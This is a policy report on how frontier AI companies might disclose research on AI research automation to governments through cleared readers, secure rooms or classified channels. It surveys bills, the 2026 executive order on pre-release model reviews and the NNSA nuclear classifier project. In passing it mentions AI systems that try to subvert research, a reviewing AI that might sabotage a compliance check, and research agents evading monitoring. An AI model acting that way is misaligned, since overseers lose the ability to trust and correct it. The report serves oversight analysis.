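# Security clearances and classified handling for frontier AI companies' research disclosures

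## What AI companies would disclose, and what clearance and classification mean

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models and increasingly use them to develop the next ones, a practice called AI research automation. It could speed up AI progress, including progress in dangerous capabilities, and leave fewer humans who understand how the research works. A government that wants to monitor or limit this automation needs research disclosures, which are information a company gives to a government or an inspector about its internal research methods, experiments, AI-run research or use of compute (the processing power that trains and runs models).

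Some of that information is close to harmless, but some would save a competitor or a foreign intelligence service years of effort. The United States has long limited who sees its secrets by vetting the readers, securing the rooms where they read, and classifying the content. People often treat these three measures as a package, and much of the argument about AI disclosures is about whether they must be used together.

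### Why the information has to come from inside

Outsiders can see a company's products and benchmark scores, but these reveal little about how much of the research is done by people and how much by AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose which research ideas to pursue. Good scores also don't translate neatly into productivity inside a company. Data on the consequences of automating research are even scarcer. For instance, outsiders don't know how often human reviewers miss errors that AI systems introduce.

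Physical surveillance is of limited help in monitoring AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) examines how governments could check compliance with a ban on certain AI research, and cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100s, a type of data-centre AI chip. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so serious validation needs larger runs that are easier to detect. Even then, measuring a data centre's power draw reveals more about the size of an experiment than about the idea behind it.

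Companies publish some of this information themselves. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic has reported on staff productivity, the role of AI in its development work, and its ability to oversee and interrupt its research agents. OpenAI has reported similar figures, along with the speed of its experiments and how often agents needed human help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a threshold at which these numbers would trigger limits. The companies also choose what to report, and Chan and colleagues note that a company could understate its automation for fear of government intervention. A regulator concerned about this will want other evidence to check the numbers against, and disclosing that evidence is more sensitive.

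### Sorting disclosures by sensitivity

What a company might hand over falls roughly into aggregate measures, risk documents (assessments and incident reports), and the methods themselves.

Aggregate measures describe the research operation without describing any piece of research: the share of projects that AI systems lead, say, or the division of compute between training and other uses. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation and its effects, some of them closer to risk reporting, and rate how sensitive each would be to share. A selection:

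| Measure | Sensitivity | What sharing it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys on productivity gains from AI | Low | Little; the answers are subjective |
| Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Moderate | The basic structure of the budget, but no techniques |
| Lists of actions AI systems may take without human approval | Moderate to high | Security practices and possible weak points |
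| Incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research | Moderate to high | Specific vulnerabilities; reasons to distrust the products |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | High | Internal strategy and decision-making |
| Division of compute among activities | High | Resources relative to competitors, and research productivity |

The bottom row shows that aggregating figures doesn't necessarily make them safe to disclose. A government wants to know how a company divides its compute because a shift towards internal inference (running models for the company's own staff and research agents), especially relative to inference for customers, is a sign of automation. A competitor wants the same figures because they show how much its rival can spend and what the rival is prioritising. In 2024, many companies stopped publishing even the amount of compute used for their main training runs.

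Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build confidential reporting systems for the two measures they rate high, the spending ratio and the subversion incidents, perhaps releasing only industry-wide totals. Totals offer limited confidentiality in an industry this small. If four companies report and the government publishes the sum, each can subtract its own figure and learn the total for the other three. An industry average would also hide whichever company had moved furthest, presumably the one the government cares about.

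Risk documents are sensitive for a different reason, which is that they can show an intruder how a company monitors its AI systems. A good incident report covers what the AI system attempted, on which task and with how much autonomy, how severe the damage was, and how the company caught it. A foreign service planning an intrusion could use a candid account of which monitoring worked and which did not. A commercial rival would mostly gain embarrassing material about a competitor. The account should become less useful to an intruder once the company has fixed the weakness, so delay protects incident reports better than it protects most things on this list. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that a bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would have companies send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

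Companies could also disclose their methods, which include training code, experiment logs and algorithmic ideas. None of the fourteen measures above requires this, so a government can learn a good deal about how far automation has gone without seeing how a company trains its models. It needs the methods for narrower purposes, such as checking that a claimed breakthrough is real or, under a research ban of the kind Scher considers, establishing whether a training run uses a forbidden technique.

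### What a method is worth

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Such insights substitute for hardware. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same performance takes an eighth of the compute after two years. No single stolen idea would provide all of that saving, but the figure gives a sense of the value of all the insights together.

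The RAND report compares this with the theft of model weights, the learned parameters that make up a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model immediately, while someone who steals a training method has to build a model first but can then apply the method to every later one. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings of answers to make a model more useful. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

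That value depends largely on who the thief is. A method is of little direct use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief who lacks them can sell it to someone who has them. The main concern is therefore that a method reaches another frontier developer, or a state that has one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with, reportedly, about a tenth of the compute and money. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The example still suggests that a developer short of chips gains a lot from good methods. Some methods stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, until the field moves on or somebody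 else has the same idea.

Experiment logs are valuable in their own right because they record which ideas failed. If many ideas look promising in small tests and then fail at scale, identifying the failures is expensive, and a rival with the logs could avoid repeating them.

### Why a short idea is harder to protect than a large file

Model weights are large files that a company can keep on a small number of guarded servers. An earlier RAND framework for protecting weights prohibits copies on laptops even at the second of its five security levels. An algorithmic idea is harder to confine because it exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides for management, and the heads of everyone who has worked with it. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, described algorithmic secrets as sometimes "just a couple lines of code".

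An important algorithmic insight can be short enough for a person to memorise, unlike a model's weights. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is conceptually compact, and participants in RAND's workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an adversary could obtain algorithmic insights. Six of these are additions to the earlier list for weights, including shoulder surfing, former employees, and drawing an idea out of someone in conversation. The ranking of threats deserves some caution because it rests on twenty experts' ratings of what seemed feasible to them, not on a count of actual leaks.

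Theft of this sort has also happened. The 2024 essay *Lock Down the Labs*, from Situational Awareness, mentions the arrest of a Chinese national who had stolen AI code from Google, and names weights and algorithmic secrets as the two assets to protect.

When an AI company discloses a method to a government, each official who reads it learns it. Searching bags at the door can't stop officials from leaving with what they remember, and nobody can take that knowledge back when they change jobs.

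### An invented disclosure

Take a case that is entirely invented. A frontier AI company tells the US government that its research agents have devised a new training method, with no human suggesting the idea, and that the method substantially cuts the compute the company needs. It attaches three items:

- the method: two pages of explanation and forty lines of code;
- the run logs: full records of 300 experiments, most of which failed;
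- the compute split: one table dividing the last quarter's compute among training, experiments, the agents themselves and paying customers.

The covering statement and the compute split give officials most of what they need to work out how far automation has gone. They need the logs to check that agents found the method and that the saving is real. They need the method itself if they have to judge whether it is dangerous or whether a rule forbids it.

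The attachments also differ in how easily they could leak and how long they would stay valuable. The logs are bulky, so guarded machines and controls on copying give them real protection, somewhat as they do for model weights. The compute split and the method are both small and therefore easier to leak, but the split goes out of date, while the method might stay valuable for years. Even the covering statement reveals something useful, since a rival who hears that a large saving exists knows that it is worth looking for.

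### Clearances, classification and the words around them

Most classified information in the United States is national security information, meaning that an official has classified it under a presidential executive order. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) still set the rules in August 2026, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a post from ISOO, the National Archives office that oversees the system. Officials mark information Confidential if its release would damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if the damage would be exceptionally grave.

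A personnel clearance is a government decision that a named person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Under the need-to-know rule, a cleared person sees only the classified information that their task requires. A facility clearance is the corresponding decision that a company may receive and hold classified information at named sites. A Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) is a room or building that the government has accredited for the most closely held intelligence material.

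Two other categories of information fall outside this system. Restricted Data is nuclear information that the Atomic Energy Act itself classifies, whoever produces it. Controlled unclassified information is government-held information that must be protected under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, but it is not classified and its readers need no clearance.

### The reader, the room and the content

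Clearance applies to a person, and securing a room involves its walls, locks and computers. Classification applies to information and changes the legal status of every copy. The three often appear together because classified content requires cleared readers and approved premises, but using cleared readers and approved premises doesn't require the content to be classified.

RAND's highest security level for algorithmic insights applies vetting and secure rooms to information that remains a company's own trade secret. It calls for isolated, physically hardened rooms with shielding against stray electronic signals, and it limits specific insights to people with clearances "or an equivalent verification process". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that companies might be unable to put some of these measures in place without government help. Scher describes using the same kind of room to stop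 forbidden research, whether or not anything in it is classified. Under an agreement restricting AI research, researchers might have to work in SCIFs without personal devices so that they could not evade monitoring.

In the invented disclosure, four cleared officials could therefore read the two-page method on paper in a SCIF and leave without a copy, while the method stayed unclassified. The company could publish it the following week. It could also keep foreign engineers on the project or show the same pages to an inspector from another country, subject to other laws such as export controls. If an official classified the method, each of those choices would need government permission. It is not obvious whether an official may legally classify something a company invented with its own money.

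The importance of the readers and the room depends on the attachment. Experts at RAND's workshop disagreed about expensive physical protection. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that shielded and soundproofed rooms were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states. They agreed far more on the danger from people, whether spies, recruited insiders or employees who talk too freely. A secure room and locked-down machines would probably provide most of the protection for the 300 run logs, but the choice of reader matters more than the room for two pages that a reader can remember.

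## Who proposes secure or classified channels, and what they propose

Few proposals combine government access to AI companies' research with security clearances. Proposals for disclosure describe what inspectors would do but are vague about how they would be vetted. Most proposals for clearances would apply them to the companies' own staff, to keep spies out. A few authors go further. Mark and Scher, for example, propose a statute that would treat some AI research much as US law treats nuclear secrets.

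### Locking the project down

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that people working on the most advanced AI should hold security clearances and work from SCIFs. In reports from 2024 and 2025, the consultancy Gladstone AI also called for government-backed security at frontier AI companies. Both were mainly worried about theft.

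Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed a more gradual approach. Companies would first tell the government how they protect their training runs and model weights. Requirements would become stricter as systems became more capable, and companies might eventually need help from intelligence agencies to withstand a foreign state. In the most ambitious scenario, the United States and its allies would train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. Under plans like these, companies would disclose their security measures more than their methods, and the government would be more like a partner in securing the work than an outside reader of it.

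### Inspectors from two governments

The most demanding disclosure rules appear in a draft treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require advance approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

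To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to disclose all its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, and both sides would have to agree in writing before the run began. The coalition's technical body could also ask for copies of the model, including the finished version, and would share information about declared runs with both governments.

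To protect this information, the draft would have staff examine the data under supervision, with logs of what they opened, and would bar inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the site. Sites that matter for national security could use more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues suggest protecting what inspectors learn about research with the originator-control rule from intelligence sharing, which requires an agency to get the originator's permission before passing information on.

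Inspectors who are barred from removing storage devices could still remember a short method. But they should learn little from code that complies with the agreement, because every technique in it is already on the approved list. The risk is greater when a company asks to add a new technique, or when an inspector finds one that isn't on the list. American clearances wouldn't eliminate this risk, since China would choose some of the inspectors.

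Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and list this as a drawback of the agreement. They describe their numerical thresholds as guesses and leave many details, including much of the monitoring, to annexes that negotiators would write later. Under a brief provision, the closest in the agreement to a classified channel, each country would set up secure infrastructure for reporting forbidden discoveries that researchers make by accident. The commentary suggests the US Department of Energy's procedures for sensitive data as a possible template.

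### Showing research without handing it over

Scher's 2026 paper builds on that draft and lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. Many, such as sting operations and rewards for whistleblowers, involve no disclosure by the company. The rest vary widely in how much of its research they would expose.

Full-time auditors inside the company would probably see the most. As a precedent, Scher cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed resident inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who works at an AI company every day will learn a lot that has no bearing on compliance.

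AI-run code review could avoid this. Software would read the company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and might output only the findings relevant to the ban. For the two-page method in the invented disclosure, it could report that the code contains a new training algorithm without revealing how the algorithm works. Scher puts this first in a rough priority order of twelve mechanisms for monitoring declared organisations. However, inspectors would need proof that the right software had reviewed the code whenever required, and the reviewing AI would have to be competent, hard to trick and not inclined to sabotage the check. The approach also answers only a narrow question, so an official who has to judge how dangerous the method is would still need to read it.

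Prepublication review exposes the least, because the authorities see only what a company was about to publish. It therefore reveals little about research the company keeps private.

SCIFs come last of the twelve. They are meant to keep researchers under observation, so they do not protect a disclosure once an official has it.

Scher describes each mechanism in about a paragraph and says that some aren't ready to use. Scher leaves open who would employ the inspectors because this is mainly a political question, and also warns that monitoring without good safeguards could leak secrets or help a government suppress its opponents.

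### Publishing most of it

IFP would send far less through protected channels. Its August 2026 report generally favours public disclosure and reserves only some particularly sensitive information for the US government. Companies would publish, among other things, how often people review work delegated to AI, how their internal models compare with their public ones, and how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues rate the division of compute as highly sensitive, so the two proposals disagree about what the public should see.

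IFP argues for publishing the industry-wide science because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand it, so publication wouldn't shift the balance between them. It also supports publishing figures about a particular company's automation, because it thinks the public interest in them outweighs any commercial harm to that company. It makes an exception for breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies don't know about.

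The argument about shared knowledge is stronger for general research findings than for the compute split. A rival may understand the science and still not know how much compute another company uses for research agents. IFP's case for publishing the split therefore depends on the public interest, and people who give more weight to competition could reasonably reject it.

IFP wouldn't force companies to publish most of this. It would limit legal mandates to areas such as risk management, incident reporting and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Companies would give some of this required information to the government confidentially, as with the risk summaries in the FRONTIER Act.

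IFP wants CAISI to place its own staff in the companies to follow major research projects, internal use of models and attitudes to risk. This is one item in a list of new powers for CAISI, and IFP doesn't specify which documents the staff could read, whether they would need clearances or what they could report back. Elsewhere in the report, IFP calls for a classified presidential memorandum to direct intelligence work on Chinese AI and the protection of American companies. This would keep the government's plans secret without classifying any company's research.

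### Clearances for the companies' own staff

In *AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 agenda for the AI security field, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues treat clearances mainly as a defence against insiders. The agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts, who ranked enhanced government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance.

The agenda describes several approaches. A federal agency could sponsor a company for a facility clearance and its staff for personnel clearances by vouching for their need to see classified information. The government could instead run selected checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Companies could also set internal access tiers for model weights, code and new techniques.

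Under these arrangements, secrets would mostly flow from the government to the company. Cleared staff could read classified warnings about the foreign services targeting them, and the company could bid for classified contracts. Neither requires the company to show its research to a regulator.

Gekker and colleagues outline projects more than they design a system. They want new legislation to specify which companies must comply and how the government would protect proprietary information it receives during vetting. They also warn that overly strict personnel rules could slow research and deter talented recruits. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells AI security assessments, and they disclose that several of their recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Their examples are audits, security testing, standards and public-private partnerships, so this conflict of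 interest is less of a concern for their advice on clearances.

### What Congress has proposed

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to disclose internal materials such as code, training data and model weights, according to a summary by the bill tracker LegisTrack. The penalty for noncompliance would be at least $1 million a day, according to *S. 2938* on Legisletter, another tracker. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a secure testing programme and a ban on deploying a system commercially until it meets the bill's safety criteria.

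The choice of department matters because its laboratories already protect Restricted Data. Gekker and colleagues consider these laboratories a natural starting point for partnerships on secure AI development. The laboratories' facilities and experience would help protect a disclosure, whether or not it was classified.

The bill fits AI research automation poorly because its ban applies to deployment and might not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, and argues that the duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, amounts to regulation in practice. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter lists no action since.

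Several bills from 2026 ask about security and safety more than research methods:

- **S. 5601:** Large AI suppliers to the Pentagon would report how they vet staff, control access and prevent model theft. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) says that they would recertify this information at least every 90 days and report acute national security risks within 72 hours.
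- **The draft Great American AI Act:** The largest developers would undergo third-party audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- **The Secure AI Development Act:** Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe a framework for testing models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents.

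An earlier proposal, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, comes closer to a classified annex. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) study how to protect advanced AI, partly by visiting facilities, and report to the congressional intelligence committees. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act* notes that each report must include an unclassified public version. That leaves room for a classified version, but it would cover threats and defences. The June 2026 executive order on voluntary model reviews uses classified benchmarks, though for testing models that are nearly ready for release.

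Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain under divided government.

### Would companies tell more?

Those who propose protected channels argue that companies will tell a government more if they expect fewer leaks. Gekker and colleagues think companies need confidence that reporting security incidents won't create disproportionate legal, reputational or competitive risks, and they recommend restricted access, limits on use and legal protection for reports made in good faith. Scher and colleagues similarly expect lighter inspection of sensitive sites to make their agreement more palatable.

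A company that discloses research to the government has to worry about government action as well as leaks. Let *p* be the chance that a disclosure reaches a rival, *L* the company's loss if it does, and *G* its loss from whatever the government does after reading the disclosure, such as delaying a release or imposing a limit. The expected loss from disclosing is then *pL* + *G*. Cleared readers and secure rooms reduce *p* but do not change *G*. Chan and colleagues are concerned that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention. That concern is about *G*, so vetting readers would not remove it.

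The argument should work best for methods, where *L* is large. It's weaker for aggregate measures, some of which Anthropic and OpenAI already publish without any protection. Legal compulsion affects the argument less than it might seem to, because staff still choose how fully to document a project and how plainly to describe it, even when a penalty of $1 million a day would make silence cost $365 million a year or more.

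Even where leaks are the main concern, security clearances address only some of them. Investigators look at a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and employment history, among other things, and lying to them can be a crime. This helps most against spies and officials who are open to bribery or blackmail.

| How a method could leak | What clearing the government's readers would do |
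|---|---|
| A foreign service has recruited an official | The investigation might reveal suspicious contacts |
| An official with heavy debts sells it | Checks on finances might catch the problem early |
| An official talks carelessly | Training and penalties would help somewhat |
| A vetted official decides to leak it | Little; Edward Snowden had a clearance when he took NSA files |
| Hackers break into the agency | Nothing; the protection has to come from the computers |
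| An official later joins a rival | Little, unless a separate rule covers unclassified trade secrets |
| A company employee steals it | Nothing, unless the company's staff are vetted too |

The last row probably matters most for many methods, because more people are likely to know a method inside the company than would read it in government. Gekker and colleagues cite a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI trade secrets, a theft that security clearances for government reviewers would not have prevented.

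As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 employees know a method, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is about 18.1%. If four officials with the same individual risk also read the method, the chance rises to about 18.5%. Perfect vetting of the officials would lower the chance by less than half a percentage point, while halving the risk from each employee would cut the original 18.1% to about 9.5%.

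The officials may be much more attractive targets. If a small office reads methods from several companies, a foreign intelligence service could get all of their secrets by recruiting one person there. If being targeted raised each official's chance of leaking to 1 in 40, the total chance of a leak would be about 26%, and vetting those four people would be well worth the effort. The case for clearing government readers therefore depends heavily on how much information is held in one place. IFP's plan to put CAISI staff inside individual companies could avoid creating such an office, provided that each person works with only one company and leaves its methods there.

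## How the US government already reviews frontier models in secret

The US government already tests some AI models before release and keeps the tests secret. A June 2026 executive order set up the arrangement, and by August officials had written detailed rules that they declined to publish. This is the nearest American precedent for a protected channel between frontier AI companies and the government. But it covers finished models, and the published part concerns their ability to attack computer systems.

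### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order came after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with a new model, which the final version cut to 30.

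The order gave a group of agencies 60 days to build two things. One was a classified benchmarking process that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations and sets a threshold for calling a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The order requires the benchmarking to be classified, although some press coverage says only that it "may" be.

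The other was a voluntary framework that gives developers three options. A developer can ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". It can also work with officials to choose those partners, which get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does, although many summaries describe the 30 days as a period before public release.

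The order classifies the government's test but not the company's model, which is instead protected by requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It therefore separates secure handling from classification in practice. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but an engineer without a clearance can't lawfully receive a classified explanation of why a model crossed the threshold, so a company could learn the result and little else.

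### The unpublished August framework

Officials finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported an official's confirmation that it was complete. On 4 August, the White House previewed it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Forlini (2026) reported the same day that there were no plans to publish it. The public knows about its contents mostly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them.

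Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, but The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the next day that the administration was considering adding them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a review would work.

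| | June order | Reported content of the August framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source, state-of-the-art, with national security risks; a source told Nolan that nobody had clearly defined the last two terms |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
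| Reviewers | The NSA director designates covered models | Officials from across the administration, with no single agency in charge |
| Protection | Confidentiality, insider-risk and intellectual-property requirements | High-security environments with detailed access logs |
| What the company learns | Assessments, "as appropriate" | Unknown |

Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the company's own employees. If so, the review would briefly restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which is where AI research automation happens. A company whose research agents run on its newest model would lose up to a month of their work and might decide not to volunteer. The phrase could also refer to government employees, in which case the restriction is an ordinary precaution against leaks.

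More evidence came from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, filed a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, then sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). An early government response ran to 132 pages but revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

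On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding everything else it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) goes through the index that the government supplied, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- the framework itself, seven pages dated 31 July;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May;
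- 28 messages to AI companies, 46 pages in all, naming the trusted partners that the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption, arguing that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage". That exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the government is in effect claiming that at least part of the framework is classified. This is hard to reconcile with the August briefing. Either the company representatives there held clearances, or they heard only unclassified parts, or much of the document could be published. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the question by 6 November.

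The 28 messages are closer to the subject of research disclosures. The government says it withheld them because it derived the partner names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. It cited the exemptions for confidential commercial information and national security. So companies have already given the government commercially sensitive information through this channel, and the government treats records built from it as national security secrets. The companies may well be happy with that, since they don't want rivals to see their customer lists, but a company might lose control over how the government labels what it handed over.

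### What the reviews miss

Under the order, the only published trigger for a review is a model's cyber capability. AI research automation could advance a long way without prompting a review, because skill at running experiments differs from skill at hacking, even if the two often improve together. The undefined phrase "national security risks" in the August framework might be broad enough to cover research automation, but outsiders have no way to check.

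The company in the hypothetical disclosure could take part fully in the review without revealing its training method, its run logs or how it divides its compute. The NSA would receive a model and measure its cyber skills. Officials couldn't tell from those tests that AI agents had devised the training method, because a model looks much the same whether people or agents came up with the method.

Another gap is that reviews may come late in a model's development. A company can ask about a model while it is still being developed, but companies have reportedly been told to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. A model that a company uses only to run its own research, and never plans to release, might never reach the government. The June order also gives officials no right to question researchers or read internal documents.

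### CAISI's agreements with the companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the Commerce Department, was already evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including unreleased ones, before the order existed. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

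According to that announcement, developers often gave CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see what a model could do without refusals. The agreements also allowed testing in classified environments. A company can thus share an unreleased model with the government under a negotiated agreement, and the government can use classified knowledge in the tests that need it. The total of 40 doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was. Like the NSA's reviews, these evaluations mainly tested models.

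CAISI's position has since weakened. The June order gives the NSA director the decision on covered models and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the process. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress had begun asking why. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

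All this matters for any plan that relies on CAISI to receive research disclosures, including IFP's proposal to place CAISI staff inside companies. Reading experiment logs requires people who understand frontier research, and $10 million doesn't pay for many of them at the salaries AI companies offer.

### Turning nuclear secrets into an unclassified test

The most complete example of cooperation across the classification boundary is a project on nuclear weapons. An AI company's staff might not recognise a dangerous answer when testing whether their model could help someone build a nuclear bomb. The people who would recognise one work with classified information and can't tell the company what they know.

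Anthropic began working on this kind of review in April 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to stop their spread. Anthropic described the results in August 2025 in *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership*. It later told Wired magazine that it had initially placed a version of Claude in a Top Secret computing environment, where NNSA specialists could test it using their classified knowledge.

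The NNSA then drew up a list of indicators, meaning topics and technical details that help distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as reactor physics or medical isotopes. Its experts wrote the list so that it could be shared outside classified settings. Anthropic described it to Wired as controlled but unclassified, so engineers without clearances could use it and other companies could adopt it.

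Anthropic then used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and tested it on several hundred artificial prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 96%. When Anthropic later ran it on real conversations with Claude, it produced some false alarms, for instance when events in the Middle East led many users to ask about nuclear issues.

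These are good figures for a first attempt, but they come from a small test. The classifier detected 94.8% of harmful prompts, so it missed about one in 19. It raised no false alarms, but a classifier that flags none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate as high as about 3%. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. The artificial prompts may also have been easier to classify than questions from a determined adversary who knows how to avoid suspicious words.

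Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, told Wired that the project was closer to security theatre. She argued that a model can't reveal nuclear secrets that were never in its training data, so testing it proves little. Her objection somewhat weakens the claim that Claude was ever dangerous in this way, but it applies less to the classifier, which monitors what users are trying to do and may be useful even if the model's answers would have been poor.

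In the nuclear project, cleared experts handled the sensitive material and produced a short, less sensitive list that people outside could act on. Reviewers of a company's research could do the same by reading the logs in a secure room and releasing only a finding such as "agents designed most of these experiments". The main difference is that the government held the nuclear secret, so the NNSA could decide for itself what to put in the list. With a training method, the company holds the secret and bears the loss if the summary gives too much away, so it would presumably want a say in the wording and might use it to soften the finding.

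### The dispute over secrecy

Smaller companies complain that they can't see the rules that might shape their market. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Some companies that work with open models don't know whether they could submit one, and they worry that customers will prefer products that look government-approved. A developer also can't plan for a threshold it doesn't know. However, a company outside the framework avoids a possible 30-day delay, which is some advantage to a firm trying to catch up.

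The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish its framework for testing AI models. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published by CBS News in September, reports the group's argument that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stricter rules, made a similar complaint, and Stan says a coalition of left and right supports the demand. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that members of Congress attacked the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc". Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency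 where people could question it.

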